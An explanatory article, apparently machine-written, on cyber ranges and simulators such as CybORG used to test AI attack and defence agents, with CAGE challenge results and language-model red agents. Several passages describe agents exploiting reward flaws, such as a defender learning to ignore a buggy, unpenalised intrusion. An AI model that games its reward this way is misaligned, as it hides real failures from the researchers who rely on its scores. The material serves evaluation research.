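# Cyber ranges as tests of AI agents: designs, dependence on human operators, and untested abilities

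## What is a cyber range?

A cyber range is an isolated computer network, real, virtual or modelled, on which people practise attacks and defences or measure how well these work. The name comes from target practice, and *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds* (Davis and Magrath, 2013), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, compares a cyber range to a shooting range for soldiers. The review gives two reasons for building a separate network. An attack on a working network may damage it and the services that depend on it, and experiments on a working network are hard to repeat under the same conditions because nobody fully controls it. *The National Cyber Range* (Christensen, 2015) gives the release of self-spreading malicious software as an example of a test that is too dangerous to run anywhere else.

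For most of their history, cyber ranges have served to train people and to test security products and military equipment. Researchers now also use them to test AI agents, which are programs that choose their own next action from what they observe. The aim is to find out how much of an attack or a defence an agent can complete without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is one of the organisations that run ranges for this purpose.

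### Origins in military training

The US Air Force began with one small exercise in 2001 and had 78 cyber simulators at three locations by 2012 (Harwell and Gore, 2012, *Synthetic Cyber Environments for Training and Exercising Cyberspace Operations*). Also in 2001, the US National Security Agency started a yearly exercise in which student teams had to keep a web server, a mail server, a database and a domain controller (the machine that manages an organisation's accounts) running under attack. The most ambitious project of the period was the National Cyber Range. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed it between about 2009 and 2012, then handed it to the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center (Tamburello, 2016, *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range*). Davis and Magrath cite an estimate that it cost US$130 million to build. By 2015, the range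 could hold up to 40,000 virtual machines and run four separate events at once, according to Christensen. It is now the National Cyber Range Complex, a set of facilities on a shared secure network. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* lists its work as testing, workforce training and mission rehearsal.

Training was the main use of the thirty or so ranges and testbeds that Davis and Magrath reviewed, and it still influences how the term is defined. The *cyber range* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes only a safe environment for hands-on training. NIST's leaflet for educators, *Cyber Ranges*, adds product development and the testing of an organisation's security.

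### A five-machine example

Suppose a small company runs five machines. Outsiders can reach only the web server, which hosts the company's website. Two workstations sit behind it, one for a clerk and one for the company's administrator. A file server holds the payroll records. The fifth machine, the account server, manages every account in the company, so whoever controls it can decide who may log in to each machine and who may open each file.

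The attacker starts on a machine outside the network, with no password and no map of the network, and must copy the payroll file from the file server.

The range's designers built one path to the payroll file. An attacker outside the network can exploit a flaw in the web server to take control of it, then use a password stored there to log in to both workstations. The clerk's workstation has nothing that helps the attacker get further, but the administrator's has a login for the account server, where the attacker can give itself permission to open the file.

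### The parts of a range

The five machines are the target hosts. The network around them consists of the connections and the rules about which machine may send traffic to which. Those rules create much of the difficulty, because an attacker who could reach all five machines directly from outside would need far less of the planted path. The attacker also needs its own machine, with the tools the test allows.

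If a network contained only these things, every message on it would come from the attacker, and a defender would easily notice. So designers add background traffic, such as staff reading web pages and sending email. Software usually generates this traffic, though people can produce it by hand. LARIAT, an American testbed that dates back to 1997, simulates users with Markov models, in which the probability of each next action depends on the current one. Even well-funded facilities are still short of realistic traffic. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office for fiscal year 2025, lists the generation of neutral and malicious traffic among military ranges' needs.

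Cyber ranges keep monitoring and scoring separate from the network under attack. The CRIS Working Group's *CRIS Cyber Range Lexicon*, a glossary that the US Defense Department cleared for release in 2015, describes one network for the event itself, another for the people who control it and a third for the sensors that record it. This separation keeps measurement from disturbing the attack and makes it harder for an attacker to reach the machine that stores the scores. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020) also describes using monitoring to check the health of the range's own services. This check helps evaluators tell a failed attack from a crashed server.

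Scoring turns the records into a result. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), a scheme for comparing ranges, gives its lowest mark for minimal manual feedback and its highest for rich analysis with automated skill tracking. In the five-machine network, the simplest score is whether the attacker obtained the payroll file. A more detailed score would give credit for each machine the attacker took over along the way.

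After a run, someone has to restore the range to its starting state. *Evaluation of vulnerability reproducibility in container-based Cyber Range* (2020) lists quick resetting and duplication among the basic functions of a range. Virtual machines are usually reset with a snapshot, a stored image of the whole state from which the next run can start. The National Cyber Range goes further and wipes all exposed equipment to a known clean condition, so that its staff can reuse machines that have hosted unknown malicious code.

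The time a range takes to reset limits what kind of agent it can serve. SIMTEX, an Air Force training simulator, could return to its starting state in under ten minutes, which is quick enough for a class of trainees. But a program that learns by trial and error may need many thousands of attempts. At ten minutes each, 10,000 resets would take about ten weeks, not counting the attempts themselves.

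### Simulation, emulation and physical testbeds

Ranges differ most in how much of the network really exists. A simulation is a program that models hosts and attacks as states and rules, with no real software under attack. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacking and defending programs, describes it as a finite state machine, meaning that the model has a limited number of states and each action moves it from one to another by rule. The company's web server would be a short record with entries such as "outsiders can reach it" and "attacker controls it". If the agent picks the action "attack the web server", the program changes the second entry from no to yes, perhaps with a fixed probability. CybORG, a simulator for training attacking and defending agents, works broadly in this way. One ordinary computer can hold many such records and reset them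 almost instantly. The weakness is that the agent can encounter only what the simulation's designers included. Davis and Magrath report doubts in several academic papers about whether results from simulations reflect reality.

An emulation runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, which are complete computers in software, and the attacker uses real tools on them. The same attack on the web server now sends real messages to a real program, and it may fail for reasons no designer wrote down, such as a time-out or a wrong setting. Emulation also costs more. Davis and Magrath suggest running about ten virtual machines on each physical one, because any more would compete for processor time and memory, and the network would stop behaving like a real one.

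Sources use the terms "simulation" and "emulation" differently. The CRIS Working Group treats emulation as a kind of simulation that accepts the same inputs and produces the same outputs as the original system. For tests of agents, it is more useful to distinguish the two by whether real software is under attack. Vyas and colleagues make the same distinction, between a coded state machine and a group of virtual machines.

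A physical testbed consists of real devices. For example, Idaho National Laboratory's testbed for industrial control systems includes 61 miles of high-voltage transmission line and seven substations. Because the equipment is real, researchers don't have to check whether it behaves realistically, but rearranging it for a new experiment is slow.

| Kind of range | What is real | The web server in the example | Main limit |
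|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the agent's choices | A record with a few entries | Rules may omit what decides a real attack |
| Emulation | Operating systems, services and tools | A virtual machine running real web software | Cost and speed of running and resetting it |
| Physical testbed | The devices as well | A computer in a rack | Expensive, and hard to rearrange |

Many ranges combine real and modelled parts, with real servers at the centre and modelled users or a modelled internet around them. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (2023) measures a range's fidelity by its average ratio of simulation to emulation, but that average doesn't show which parts are real. In a test of an attacking agent, modelling the office workers around real servers may lose little, while modelling the servers removes most of the technical work.

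### The stages of an attack

Security specialists call the ordered stages of an intrusion an attack chain. Tamburello gives a typical list: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing a means of attack), delivery (getting it to the target), exploitation (using it to break in), control (taking command of the machine), execution (carrying out the attacker's objective) and persistence (making sure the attacker can stay).

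The list fits an attack on one machine well, but it has no separate stage for moving between machines, which is much of the work in attacking a network. The first machine or account that an attacker controls inside a network is called its foothold. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The payroll thief gains a foothold on the web server, then moves laterally to the administrator's workstation, the account server and the file server. After each move it has to survey the network again, because it can now reach machines that were invisible from outside. The chain is therefore more like a loop that the attacker repeats from a better position each time.

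### Attackers, defenders and two kinds of agent

Exercises on cyber ranges have long divided participants into teams named by colour. The red team attacks, the blue team defends, a white team referees, and sometimes a gray team plays ordinary users. Red and blue agents are programs that take the place of the attackers and defenders. Vyas and colleagues see red agents chiefly as a way to develop and strengthen the blue agents that organisations would eventually deploy. Tests of what an AI attacker could do to a real network evaluate the red agent itself, often without a defender.

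The word "agent" refers to two different kinds of program. The older kind is trained by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the program receives an observation, picks an action from a fixed list and gets a numerical reward, say 1 for each new machine and 10 for the payroll file. Over many attempts, the training procedure makes the choices that led to high totals more likely. Such an agent typically starts with no knowledge of computers, and what it learns may be specific to the network it trained on. It needs many attempts that each take little time and computing power, which simulations provide.

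In the newer kind of agent, a language model chooses the actions. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Because it can only produce text on its own, the software around it, called a scaffold, gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the attacker's machine, and the model uses the output to write the next command. The agent has a good deal of knowledge about operating systems and known flaws from its training text, and it can try to attack an unfamiliar network. It can also enter any command its tools accept instead of choosing from a fixed list. Emulations therefore suit it better than a simulation with a few dozen abstract actions, which would leave most of that ability unused.

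### What a range measures that a puzzle does not

Most tests of hacking skill cover much less than a network. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained puzzle that the player solves by finding a secret string. A single-vulnerability benchmark is a collection of programs, each with one known flaw that the agent has to find or exploit. In both, the designer decides where the agent should look and what counts as finishing.

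The five-machine network could supply several such puzzles, one for each machine on the planted path. An agent might solve each one separately and still never reach the payroll file. It has to choose between two workstations without knowing that one is a dead end, and take the account server before the file server, which holds the objective. It also has to recognise that a password from the web server, useless when found, later opens a workstation. Vyas and colleagues similarly distinguish single-step programs, which consider only the next outcome, from sequential ones, which must cross a network before the action that counts.

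An agent's scores on puzzles do not determine how well it will do on a range. The planted path runs through four machines. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each one, and the attempts are assumed for simplicity to be independent, its chance of completing the whole path is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. An agent that can try again after a failure will do better than this, and an agent that overlooks the stored password will do worse, however good it is at each machine.

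A test labelled a "range" does not always involve an attack across several machines. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of tests for AI agents, has a category for cyber ranges, with 10 ranges and 14 challenges. Some of these look closer to single-machine puzzles. One requires the agent to break in through a website and then gain administrator's rights, and another requires it to analyze recorded traffic and reverse-engineer a program. Whether a test measures an agent's ability to link steps depends on whether the route to the objective crosses several machines.

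One advantage of separate puzzles over a range is that they test each skill even if the agent fails at another. In the range, an agent that fails at the company's web server never reaches the other four machines, so the run gives no evidence of what it could have done there.

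## How does a simulator such as CybORG test an agent?

A simulator tests an agent in a turn-based game. After each action, the program updates its record of the network and returns a reward and the part of the record the agent could plausibly see. The agent's score is the sum of its rewards. Most of the results below come from CybORG, which *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) calls the most prominent simulator for training automated defenders.

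### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such a game as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP has six parts, written (S, A, O, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the network at one moment.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- O is the set of observations the agent can receive.
- T(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and gives the agent observation o.
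- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation o but not the state s.

The five-machine company network from the previous section has 3⁵ = 243 possible states if the record shows only whether the attacker has no access, an ordinary user's access or an administrator's access to each machine. Adding whether the attacker has found the password stored on the web server doubles this to 486. The count grows quickly with network size, and for 13 machines the three access levels alone give about 1.6 million states.

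At the start, the attacker sees very little of this. It can scan the web server and learn which services run there, but the scan reveals nothing about the file server. The defender knows every machine, but a break-in that triggers no alert changes the state without changing what the defender sees. Neither side can choose its actions well from its latest observation alone. An attacker that finds a password in step 4 and needs it in step 9 must have some memory of it.

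An episode is one run of the game, from the starting state until the agent reaches its objective or the steps run out. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, so preparing for it can still raise the total, but getting it sooner raises the total more.

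The definition covers a single agent, but a network under attack has at least two. If the opponent follows a fixed script, the probabilities in T can include its moves as part of the network's behavior. If both sides learn, each agent needs its own actions, observations and rewards, and learning becomes harder because the opponent keeps changing.

### CybORG's scenarios, actions and two modes

CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym) is a toolkit for training reinforcement-learning agents. It uses the same interface as OpenAI Gym, a general toolkit of this kind. *CybORG* (Baillie, Standen and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which the same scenario can run either as a simulation, for training that may take millions of episodes, or as an emulation, for realism.

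Each game starts from a scenario file, a short text file that lists the machines, the subnets (sections of the network) and the actions open to each side. It also sets what each agent knows at the start and its reward rule. Separate files describe the types of machine, with their operating systems, services, accounts and passwords. To build the company network, a designer would write an entry for each of the five machines and specify which machines can send traffic to which others.

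A scenario can include red agents, blue agents and neutral ones, which CybORG's users call green. Green agents represent the staff, so a scenario can penalise a defender that makes the network unusable to keep the attacker out.

In the 2020 design, each simulated action has preconditions, effects, a cost and a probability of success. The preconditions for logging in to the administrator's workstation, for instance, would be that the attacker holds the password and controls a machine that can reach the workstation. The effect would be to change the workstation's entry from "no access" to "attacker has access". The designer might set the probability of success at 0.9. If a precondition isn't met, the action fails and the agent loses a turn.

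*CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on the same program, describes the structured list that the agent receives after each action. One entry gives the action's outcome as successful, unsuccessful or unknown. The others are grouped by machine and cover each machine's network connections, open sessions, users, operating system and running processes. The simulator tracks details such as individual files and connections so that an action is less likely to succeed in the simulation when it would fail on a real machine.

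Baillie and colleagues tried the simulation on a network of nine machines in three subnets. A red agent had to gain privileged access to one machine in the secure subnet, and some routes were dead ends. It trained for 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, or at most a million steps in total. The simulation is designed to run thousands of interactions per second. At 1,000 per second, a million steps would take about 17 minutes, not counting the time the agent spends learning. The trained agent consistently captured the target. However, the agent also captured it early in training by choosing actions at random, so the number of steps an agent needed is better evidence of skill than whether it captured the target.

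In emulation, CybORG builds the network from the same scenario file on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Standen and colleagues define every action twice, as a change of state for the simulation and as a command for the emulation. CybORG runs the command on one of the virtual machines, reads the output and converts it into the list the agent would have received in simulation. Attackers trained in the simulator succeeded in about two thirds of their emulated runs.

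### The CAGE challenges

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, a series of public competitions on CybORG. Entrants submit blue agents, and the organisers score them against attackers that the organisers wrote.

According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the first CAGE challenge came out in August 2021, the second in April 2022 and the third in September 2022. CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 each have one agent defending a small company network. CAGE 3 has several agents defending a network of drones. In CAGE 4, a team of five agents defends a company network and can exchange only short messages.

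CAGE 2's organisers, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), published the fullest analysis of it in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. The CAGE 2 network supports a factory and has three subnets. The first holds ordinary users' machines, and the second holds the defender's machine and the servers that support them. The third holds three other machines and the operational server, which the factory needs to function. The attacker starts with administrator control of one user's machine and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

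The blue agent picks one of 145 actions at each step. It can do nothing, monitor the whole network, or apply one of eleven other actions to one of 13 machines (2 + 11 × 13 = 145). One of the eleven examines a machine closely, and eight set up decoys, which are fake services that waste the attacker's time. Another, Remove, ends the attacker's access if the attacker has only an ordinary user's rights on the machine. The last, Restore, returns the machine to a clean state even if the attacker has an administrator's rights.

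To disrupt a machine, the red agent has to find it, find the services on it, exploit one of them, gain an administrator's rights and then carry out the disruption. The organisers wrote three scripted attackers:

- B-line knows the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server.
- Meander has no map and tries to take over every machine in a subnet before it goes on to the next.
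- Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone.

After every step, the simulator calculates the defender's reward as

R = −0.1 × (h − 1) − v − b − 10 × i

where h is the number of ordinary machines and v the number of servers on which the attacker has an administrator's rights. The value of b is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the defender can never remove the attacker from its starting machine.

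| What happens in a step | Effect on the defender's reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker controls an ordinary machine | −0.1 for each, except the starting machine |
| Attacker controls a server | −1 for each |
| Defender restores a machine | −1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |

The best possible total is therefore zero.

### Seven steps on the company network

The same rule works for the company network with small changes. Let opening the payroll file take the place of disrupting the operational server, at −10. The attacker starts outside the network, so there is no starting machine to leave out of the count. Assume also that the stored passwords give it an administrator's rights wherever it logs in, and that the defender's action takes effect first in each step. A poorly trained defender might then produce this episode:

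| Step | Red agent | Blue agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scans the web server | Monitors the network | 0 |
| 2 | Breaks in with an ordinary user's rights | Monitors the network | 0 |
| 3 | Gains an administrator's rights there | Examines the web server | −1 |
| 4 | Takes over the clerk's workstation | Uses Remove on the web server, which fails | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 |
| 5 | Takes over the administrator's workstation | Restores the clerk's workstation | −1 − 0.1 − 1 = −2.1 |
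| 6 | Takes over the account server | Monitors the network | −2 − 0.1 = −2.1 |
| 7 | Opens the payroll file | Monitors the network | −2 − 0.1 − 10 = −12.1 |

The defender's total score is −18.4. It tried Remove one step too late, when the attacker already had administrator rights on the web server. It then lost points for using Restore on the clerk's workstation, even though the attacker could go no further from there.

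If the defender had used Remove in step 3, the attacker would have lost its access before extending it and would have had to break in again. The reward for that step would have been zero. A defender that removed the attacker every time would finish with a total reward of zero. Remove carries no penalty, but the defender can treat only one machine per step and has to know which one.

The weights in the formula also affect what an agent learns. The penalty for one Restore equals the penalty for ten steps with an attacker on a workstation. If an episode has fewer than ten steps left and the attacker goes no further, the agent scores better by leaving the workstation compromised. This would be a bad habit to learn, because a real company's network still has to be defended after any given step. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, warn that rewards combining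 many penalties and incentives help an agent learn in a complex network but can also push it towards riskier solutions.

### How defenders scored in CAGE 2

Kiely and colleagues ran the entrants' eighteen agents against each of the three attackers in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes for each combination. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the average total reward of four agents over 100 steps.

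| Agent and method | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: specialised networks, a selector and fixed rules | −14.0 to −13.5 | −16.8 to −16.4 |
| Agent 2: many networks that vote on each action | −11.8 to −11.0 | −19.7 to −19.1 |
| Agent 16: one network | −56.9 to −51.1 | −30.6 to −26.8 |
| Agent 17: several networks that vote, with a different learning method | −25.1 to −22.8 | −69.3 to −66.5 |

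Agent 2's penalties against B-line over 100 steps totalled little more than the penalty for one disruption of the operational server. Almost all the agents scored zero against Sleep, so they had learned not to restore healthy machines. The only entry without a neural network, a search method, scored lowest and was too slow to complete the evaluation.

Agents with similar scores sometimes defended in very different ways. Agent 2 set up many decoys. The defender installs a decoy in one step, and the attacker usually wastes at least two steps on it before detecting that the service is fake. Agent 1 relied more on examining machines and removing the attacker before it gained an administrator's rights. The score alone would not show this difference, so the organisers also compared how often each agent chose each kind of action.

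The most successful class of entries used several neural networks, each trained against one attacker, and a selector that identified which attacker it was facing. This strategy suits the competition because there are only three attackers and entrants could train against them. Its success is weaker evidence that an agent could defend a company, where the defender doesn't know the attacker's script in advance. *Beyond CAGE*, a 2022 paper, tests how well such defenders cope with changed conditions, and *CybORG++* (2024) provides a debugged version of CAGE 2.

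### Language models as defenders in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 has a larger network and a harder task. The network includes a headquarters network, a contractor's network where the attacker starts, and two deployed military networks, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone. Each episode has a planning phase and two missions, and the connections allowed between zones change from one stage to the next. Green agents use the network throughout and occasionally fall for a phishing message, which gives the attacker access to another machine. The defenders lose points when green agents cannot do their work, whether the attacker or the defenders caused the interruption.

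Castro and colleagues put language models into this game by turning each agent's observation into text and asking the model to reply with one action and a reason for it. They compared a team of five language-model agents with five agents trained by reinforcement learning, which used a method from one of the best entries in the competition. Across several scripted attackers, the trained team averaged −493 and the language-model team, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, averaged −2,547. The language-model team also took about 104 times as long to run, not counting the trained team's training time.

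The gap is large, but much of it may come from the set-up. The trained agents had learned from the reward that decided the score, while GPT-4o-mini's prompt did not mention a reward or even that the network was a simulation. Each request gave the model only the current observation and the last action, although memory matters a great deal in a partially observable game. Each setting also had only two episodes of 500 steps. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models would score.

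The reasons the models gave point to a specific weakness. Castro and colleagues examined the log of a team with one agent running on another OpenAI model, o3-mini, and four agents trained by reinforcement learning. The o3-mini agent mostly set up decoys and examined machines. It avoided Restore, possibly because the prompt warned that restoring a machine would interrupt staff. It also sometimes misread its teammates' messages, for example by attributing a warning to the wrong agent.

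The reward measures whether staff can use the network, so it largely fails to reflect an intrusion that causes little disruption. Against one attacker, the language-model team scored worse than a team that did nothing. Castro and colleagues argue that the score was misleading in this case, because the attacker gained high privileges but disrupted only a few machines.

### Language models as attackers

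Most work with CybORG trains defenders, but Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, used CAGE 4 to test attackers. The red agent faced five blue agents running what they call the strongest published defence for this challenge. It could choose from ten actions: four for reconnaissance, one to exploit a service, one to gain higher privileges, two to disrupt services, one to withdraw and one to do nothing.

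The main design divides the work between two programs. Every 20 steps, or after a failed action, a language model reads a summary of the computer network and chooses a goal, a target and a level of risk. A smaller neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, then picks the action at each step. It earns extra reward for progress along the attack chain, such as 0.5 points for scanning a machine and 5 for gaining access to one. It gains 1 point when its action matches the language model's plan and loses 0.3 when it does not.

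| Attacker | Episodes with at least one new machine compromised, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Language model with trained controller, four versions | 182 to 200 (91 to 100%) |
| Best language model alone (QwQ-32B) | 60 (30%) |
| Trained controller alone | 0 (0%) |

Of the 14 language models that Shaikh and colleagues tested alone, eight never compromised a machine beyond the starting one. Larger models did not consistently do better. In the Qwen3 family, the two smallest models succeeded a few times, while those with 4 billion parameters or more explored the network but never tried to exploit anything. Foundation-Sec-8B, a model trained on security texts, attempted 21,746 attack actions, or about 109 per episode, but succeeded in only 13 episodes.

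These results support combining a planner with a trained controller, but the comparison with the controller alone is weak. That controller got stuck repeating one reconnaissance action, but Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the reward for the combined system and did not tune it for use without the planner. The main measure also sets a low bar for the attacker, who succeeds by compromising one machine in up to 500 steps, even without reaching anything valuable. The largest language model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the failures of language models working alone do not show that the strongest current systems would fail.

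### How other simulators differ

CybORG is one of several simulators, which differ in how much of a network they model and in which side learns. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim models an attacker that is already inside a company network and moves between machines. The Network Attack Simulator (NASim) models a complete but simplified penetration test, which is an authorised attack to find weaknesses. Yawning Titan reduces the network to an abstract graph of connected points.

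In CyGIL, the agent acts only on an emulated network, not a simulated one. Li, Fayad and Taylor (2021) argue that a simulator becomes very hard to build as it gets more detailed, because the number of states grows so fast. The agent acts through CALDERA, a tool that automates known attack techniques, and can choose from more than 270 actions against Windows machines and more than 180 against Linux machines.

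| Environment | What it models | Which side learns | Level of abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBattleSim | Movement between machines after a break-in | Red, against a simple fixed defender | High: machines are points with listed flaws |
| NASim | Machines, subnets, firewalls and services | Red | High: movement between machines is part of "exploit" |
| Yawning Titan | A graph of connected points | Blue | Very high: no real services or tools |
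| CybORG | Machines with sessions, users, files and processes | Red or blue | Medium in simulation, low in emulation |
| CyGIL | An emulated network with real operating systems | Red in the first version | Low: real tools carry out each action |

The table shows the original versions of the simulators, some of which have since been extended. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), for example, extends Microsoft's simulator to train both attacking and defending agents. Scores are not comparable across environments, or even across CAGE challenges. A score of −493 in CAGE 4 is not necessarily worse than −14 in CAGE 2, because the networks, penalties and episode lengths differ.

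### What an abstract action leaves out

In all these environments, the agent picks attacks from a list of actions, such as "exploit a service", without having to build them. In CybORG's simulation, the program then checks the preconditions, applies the probability of success and updates the record. A human attacker would have to identify the software, find a flaw in it, prepare an attack that works on that version and, if it failed, work out why. Baillie and colleagues deliberately left this work out because an algorithm can find the best sequence of actions without knowing how any of them works.

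They had seen the risk in an earlier simulator, CANDLES, where the attacker could discover a new exploit as one of its actions. They called this unrealistic because a real team would need a lot of time and resources to do the same. A designer can give such an action a high cost or a low probability of success. But the designer chooses those numbers, and they are the same for every agent, so they don't measure whether the agent under test could have found the exploit.

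Emulation uses real software, which makes the outcome of an action more realistic, but the agent still only chooses the action. In CybORG's emulation, a ready-made command carries it out, and in CyGIL the attack tool does. CyGIL's agent sees that it has found a machine but not the machine's exact address, which the software fills in when it builds the command. Li and colleagues designed it this way so that a policy would not depend on details that change from one network to the next.

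Defenders have the same limitation. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that CAGE 2 lacks the range of actions that human defenders have. Abstract actions can also mislead an agent with some knowledge of real security. When Castro and colleagues left the definition of Remove out of their prompt, the language model interpreted Remove as disconnecting the machine from the network, but in CybORG the action deletes malicious processes.

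A score in CybORG is therefore evidence about planning, meaning whether the agent picks useful targets, acts in the right order and responds in time with incomplete information. An agent could get a perfect score without being able to write a working command. Finding an unknown flaw in the company's web server would not help it in the simulation, because no action on the list would let it use the flaw.

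## Do results from a simulator carry over to working machines?

Some agents trained in a simulator have also worked on emulated networks, most reliably when researchers built the simulator from measurements of the same network. Their scores often fall sharply when the network, the attacker or the alerts differ from those in training. Researchers call the difference between a simulator and the system it represents the "sim-to-real gap", although most tests use an emulated network as the "real" system, not a working company's network.

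Few studies measure how much results differ between simulators and working machines. CybORG's developers tested their trained attackers in emulation. According to *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023), however, the developers never published the emulator and later stopped work on it, so other researchers could not repeat the test.

### What has to match

A policy learned in a simulator still works elsewhere if the same actions remain the best ones, so some errors in the simulator do little harm. Suppose a login to the administrator's workstation succeeds 90 percent of the time in a simulation of the five-machine company network, but only 70 percent of the time on the real network. The attacker will need about 1.4 attempts on average instead of 1.1, but logging in is still its best move because the network has no other route to the account server.

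Errors that change which action is best are more serious. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found several when they moved defenders from a simulator to 37 virtual machines on Crate, a range owned by the Swedish Defence Research Agency.

Some actions had effects that the simulator lacked. One command cut a machine off from the other subnets, but its first version also blocked the machine's alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. Another command deleted user accounts. The attacker usually took over the account with full control of the machine, and deleting that account broke the machine.

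Failure rates differed too. The defenders acted as if their commands always worked, but some never ran, for instance because a queue in the monitoring software was full. A defender could then treat a machine as shut down while the attacker was still using it.

The observations also have to match. In the simulator, the defender received direct evidence of the attacker's steps, while on the range it had only alerts. Because of a technical mistake, the alerts never showed the attacker connecting to another subnet during the evaluation. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, warn against "magic" observations, which contain facts that no real monitoring tool could supply, such as a reliable list of compromised machines.

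Timing is harder to reproduce. In a turn-based simulator, restoring the company's web server takes one turn, and the attacker gets one move in that time. If restoring a real server takes ten minutes, the attacker may make dozens of moves. Hicks and colleagues describe converting continuous network activity into separate steps as an open problem.

### How an agent can exploit an error

Training reinforces any behavior that scores well in the simulator, including behavior that scores well only because of a bug. *CybORG++* reports such a bug in CAGE 2, where only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the defender's penalty for a compromised machine.

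Suppose the company simulator has the same bug. The attacker can take over the web server through flaw A or flaw B, and the alerts show which flaw it used. The defender should lose 1 point for each step in which the attacker controls the server, but the program applies this penalty only for flaw A. In a 50-step episode, the attacker uses flaw B to take over the server in step 10 and goes no further. The defender loses 1 point for restoring the server, which permanently removes the attacker.

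| Defender's response | Score in the faulty simulator | Score under the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the server in step 11 | −1 | −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −41 |

Training would teach the defender to ignore flaw B, and its rising score would give the researchers no warning.

*CybORG++* lists other bugs in CAGE 2. The program labelled one decoy as another, and the defender could not remove a third kind of decoy. On some machines, exploits that should have worked failed, and on others the defender's observations often did not show a break-in. The bugs probably influenced the strategies that agents learned, although nobody has measured by how much. The CybORG++ toolkit includes a corrected version of CAGE 2 and an expanded guide to its rules.

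It also includes MiniCAGE, a lighter program that reproduces the same game. In four tests of increasing size, MiniCAGE ran about 15, 65, 950 and 800 times as fast as the original. The 950-fold gain came from running 100 games in parallel on one processor. MiniCAGE leaves out bulky files and complex processes, and it replaces the choice of decoys with one action per machine that installs the strongest decoy.

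To check that MiniCAGE agreed with CAGE 2, the developers ran three simple defenders against two attackers for 500 episodes per pair. The average scores matched closely, which is good evidence that MiniCAGE reproduces CAGE 2 for those strategies. The comparison did not test whether either program behaves like a real network.

Emulation can still produce misleading scores. For several rounds of the Swedish experiment, the attacking program malfunctioned, and Nyberg and colleagues credited their defenders with stopping it. They found the fault only when a defender that did nothing scored very well. From then on, they began each day by running the attacker without a defender.

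### Trained defenders on altered networks

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, tested what happens when a defender's training network differs from the one it has to protect. They took six defenders that they had entered in CAGE 2 and, without retraining them, ran them on three altered versions of the network:

- In the first, four users' machines exchanged operating systems and services, and the attacker's routes through them changed.
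- In the second, two servers exchanged operating systems and services, but the routes stayed the same.
- In the third, the machines stayed the same and the attacker had extra routes from users' machines to the servers.

The table gives the results for four of the six. Each score is the sum of the average rewards against two attackers at three episode lengths, and the best possible score is zero.

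| Defender | Original network | Users' machines exchanged | Servers exchanged | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many neural networks that vote | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One network trained on a series of set-ups | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| One network with tuned settings | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| One network for the action, one for the target | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

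The penalties of the voting defender, which had finished second in the competition, roughly tripled on the first two altered networks. In CybORG, each position in the defender's observation always refers to the same machine, so an agent can learn facts about a particular machine without learning how to recognise its type. Decoys work only on certain operating systems, and after the exchange the defenders were probably installing the wrong decoys.

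Even so, the trained defenders scored far higher than a simple rule that restores machines. The rule scored about −824 on the original network, and its score changed by only a few percent on the others.

Wolk and colleagues expect real mismatches to look more like the extra routes, because a company usually knows what its machines run but not every path between them. But they acknowledge that even sophisticated organisations struggle to keep accurate records of their equipment.

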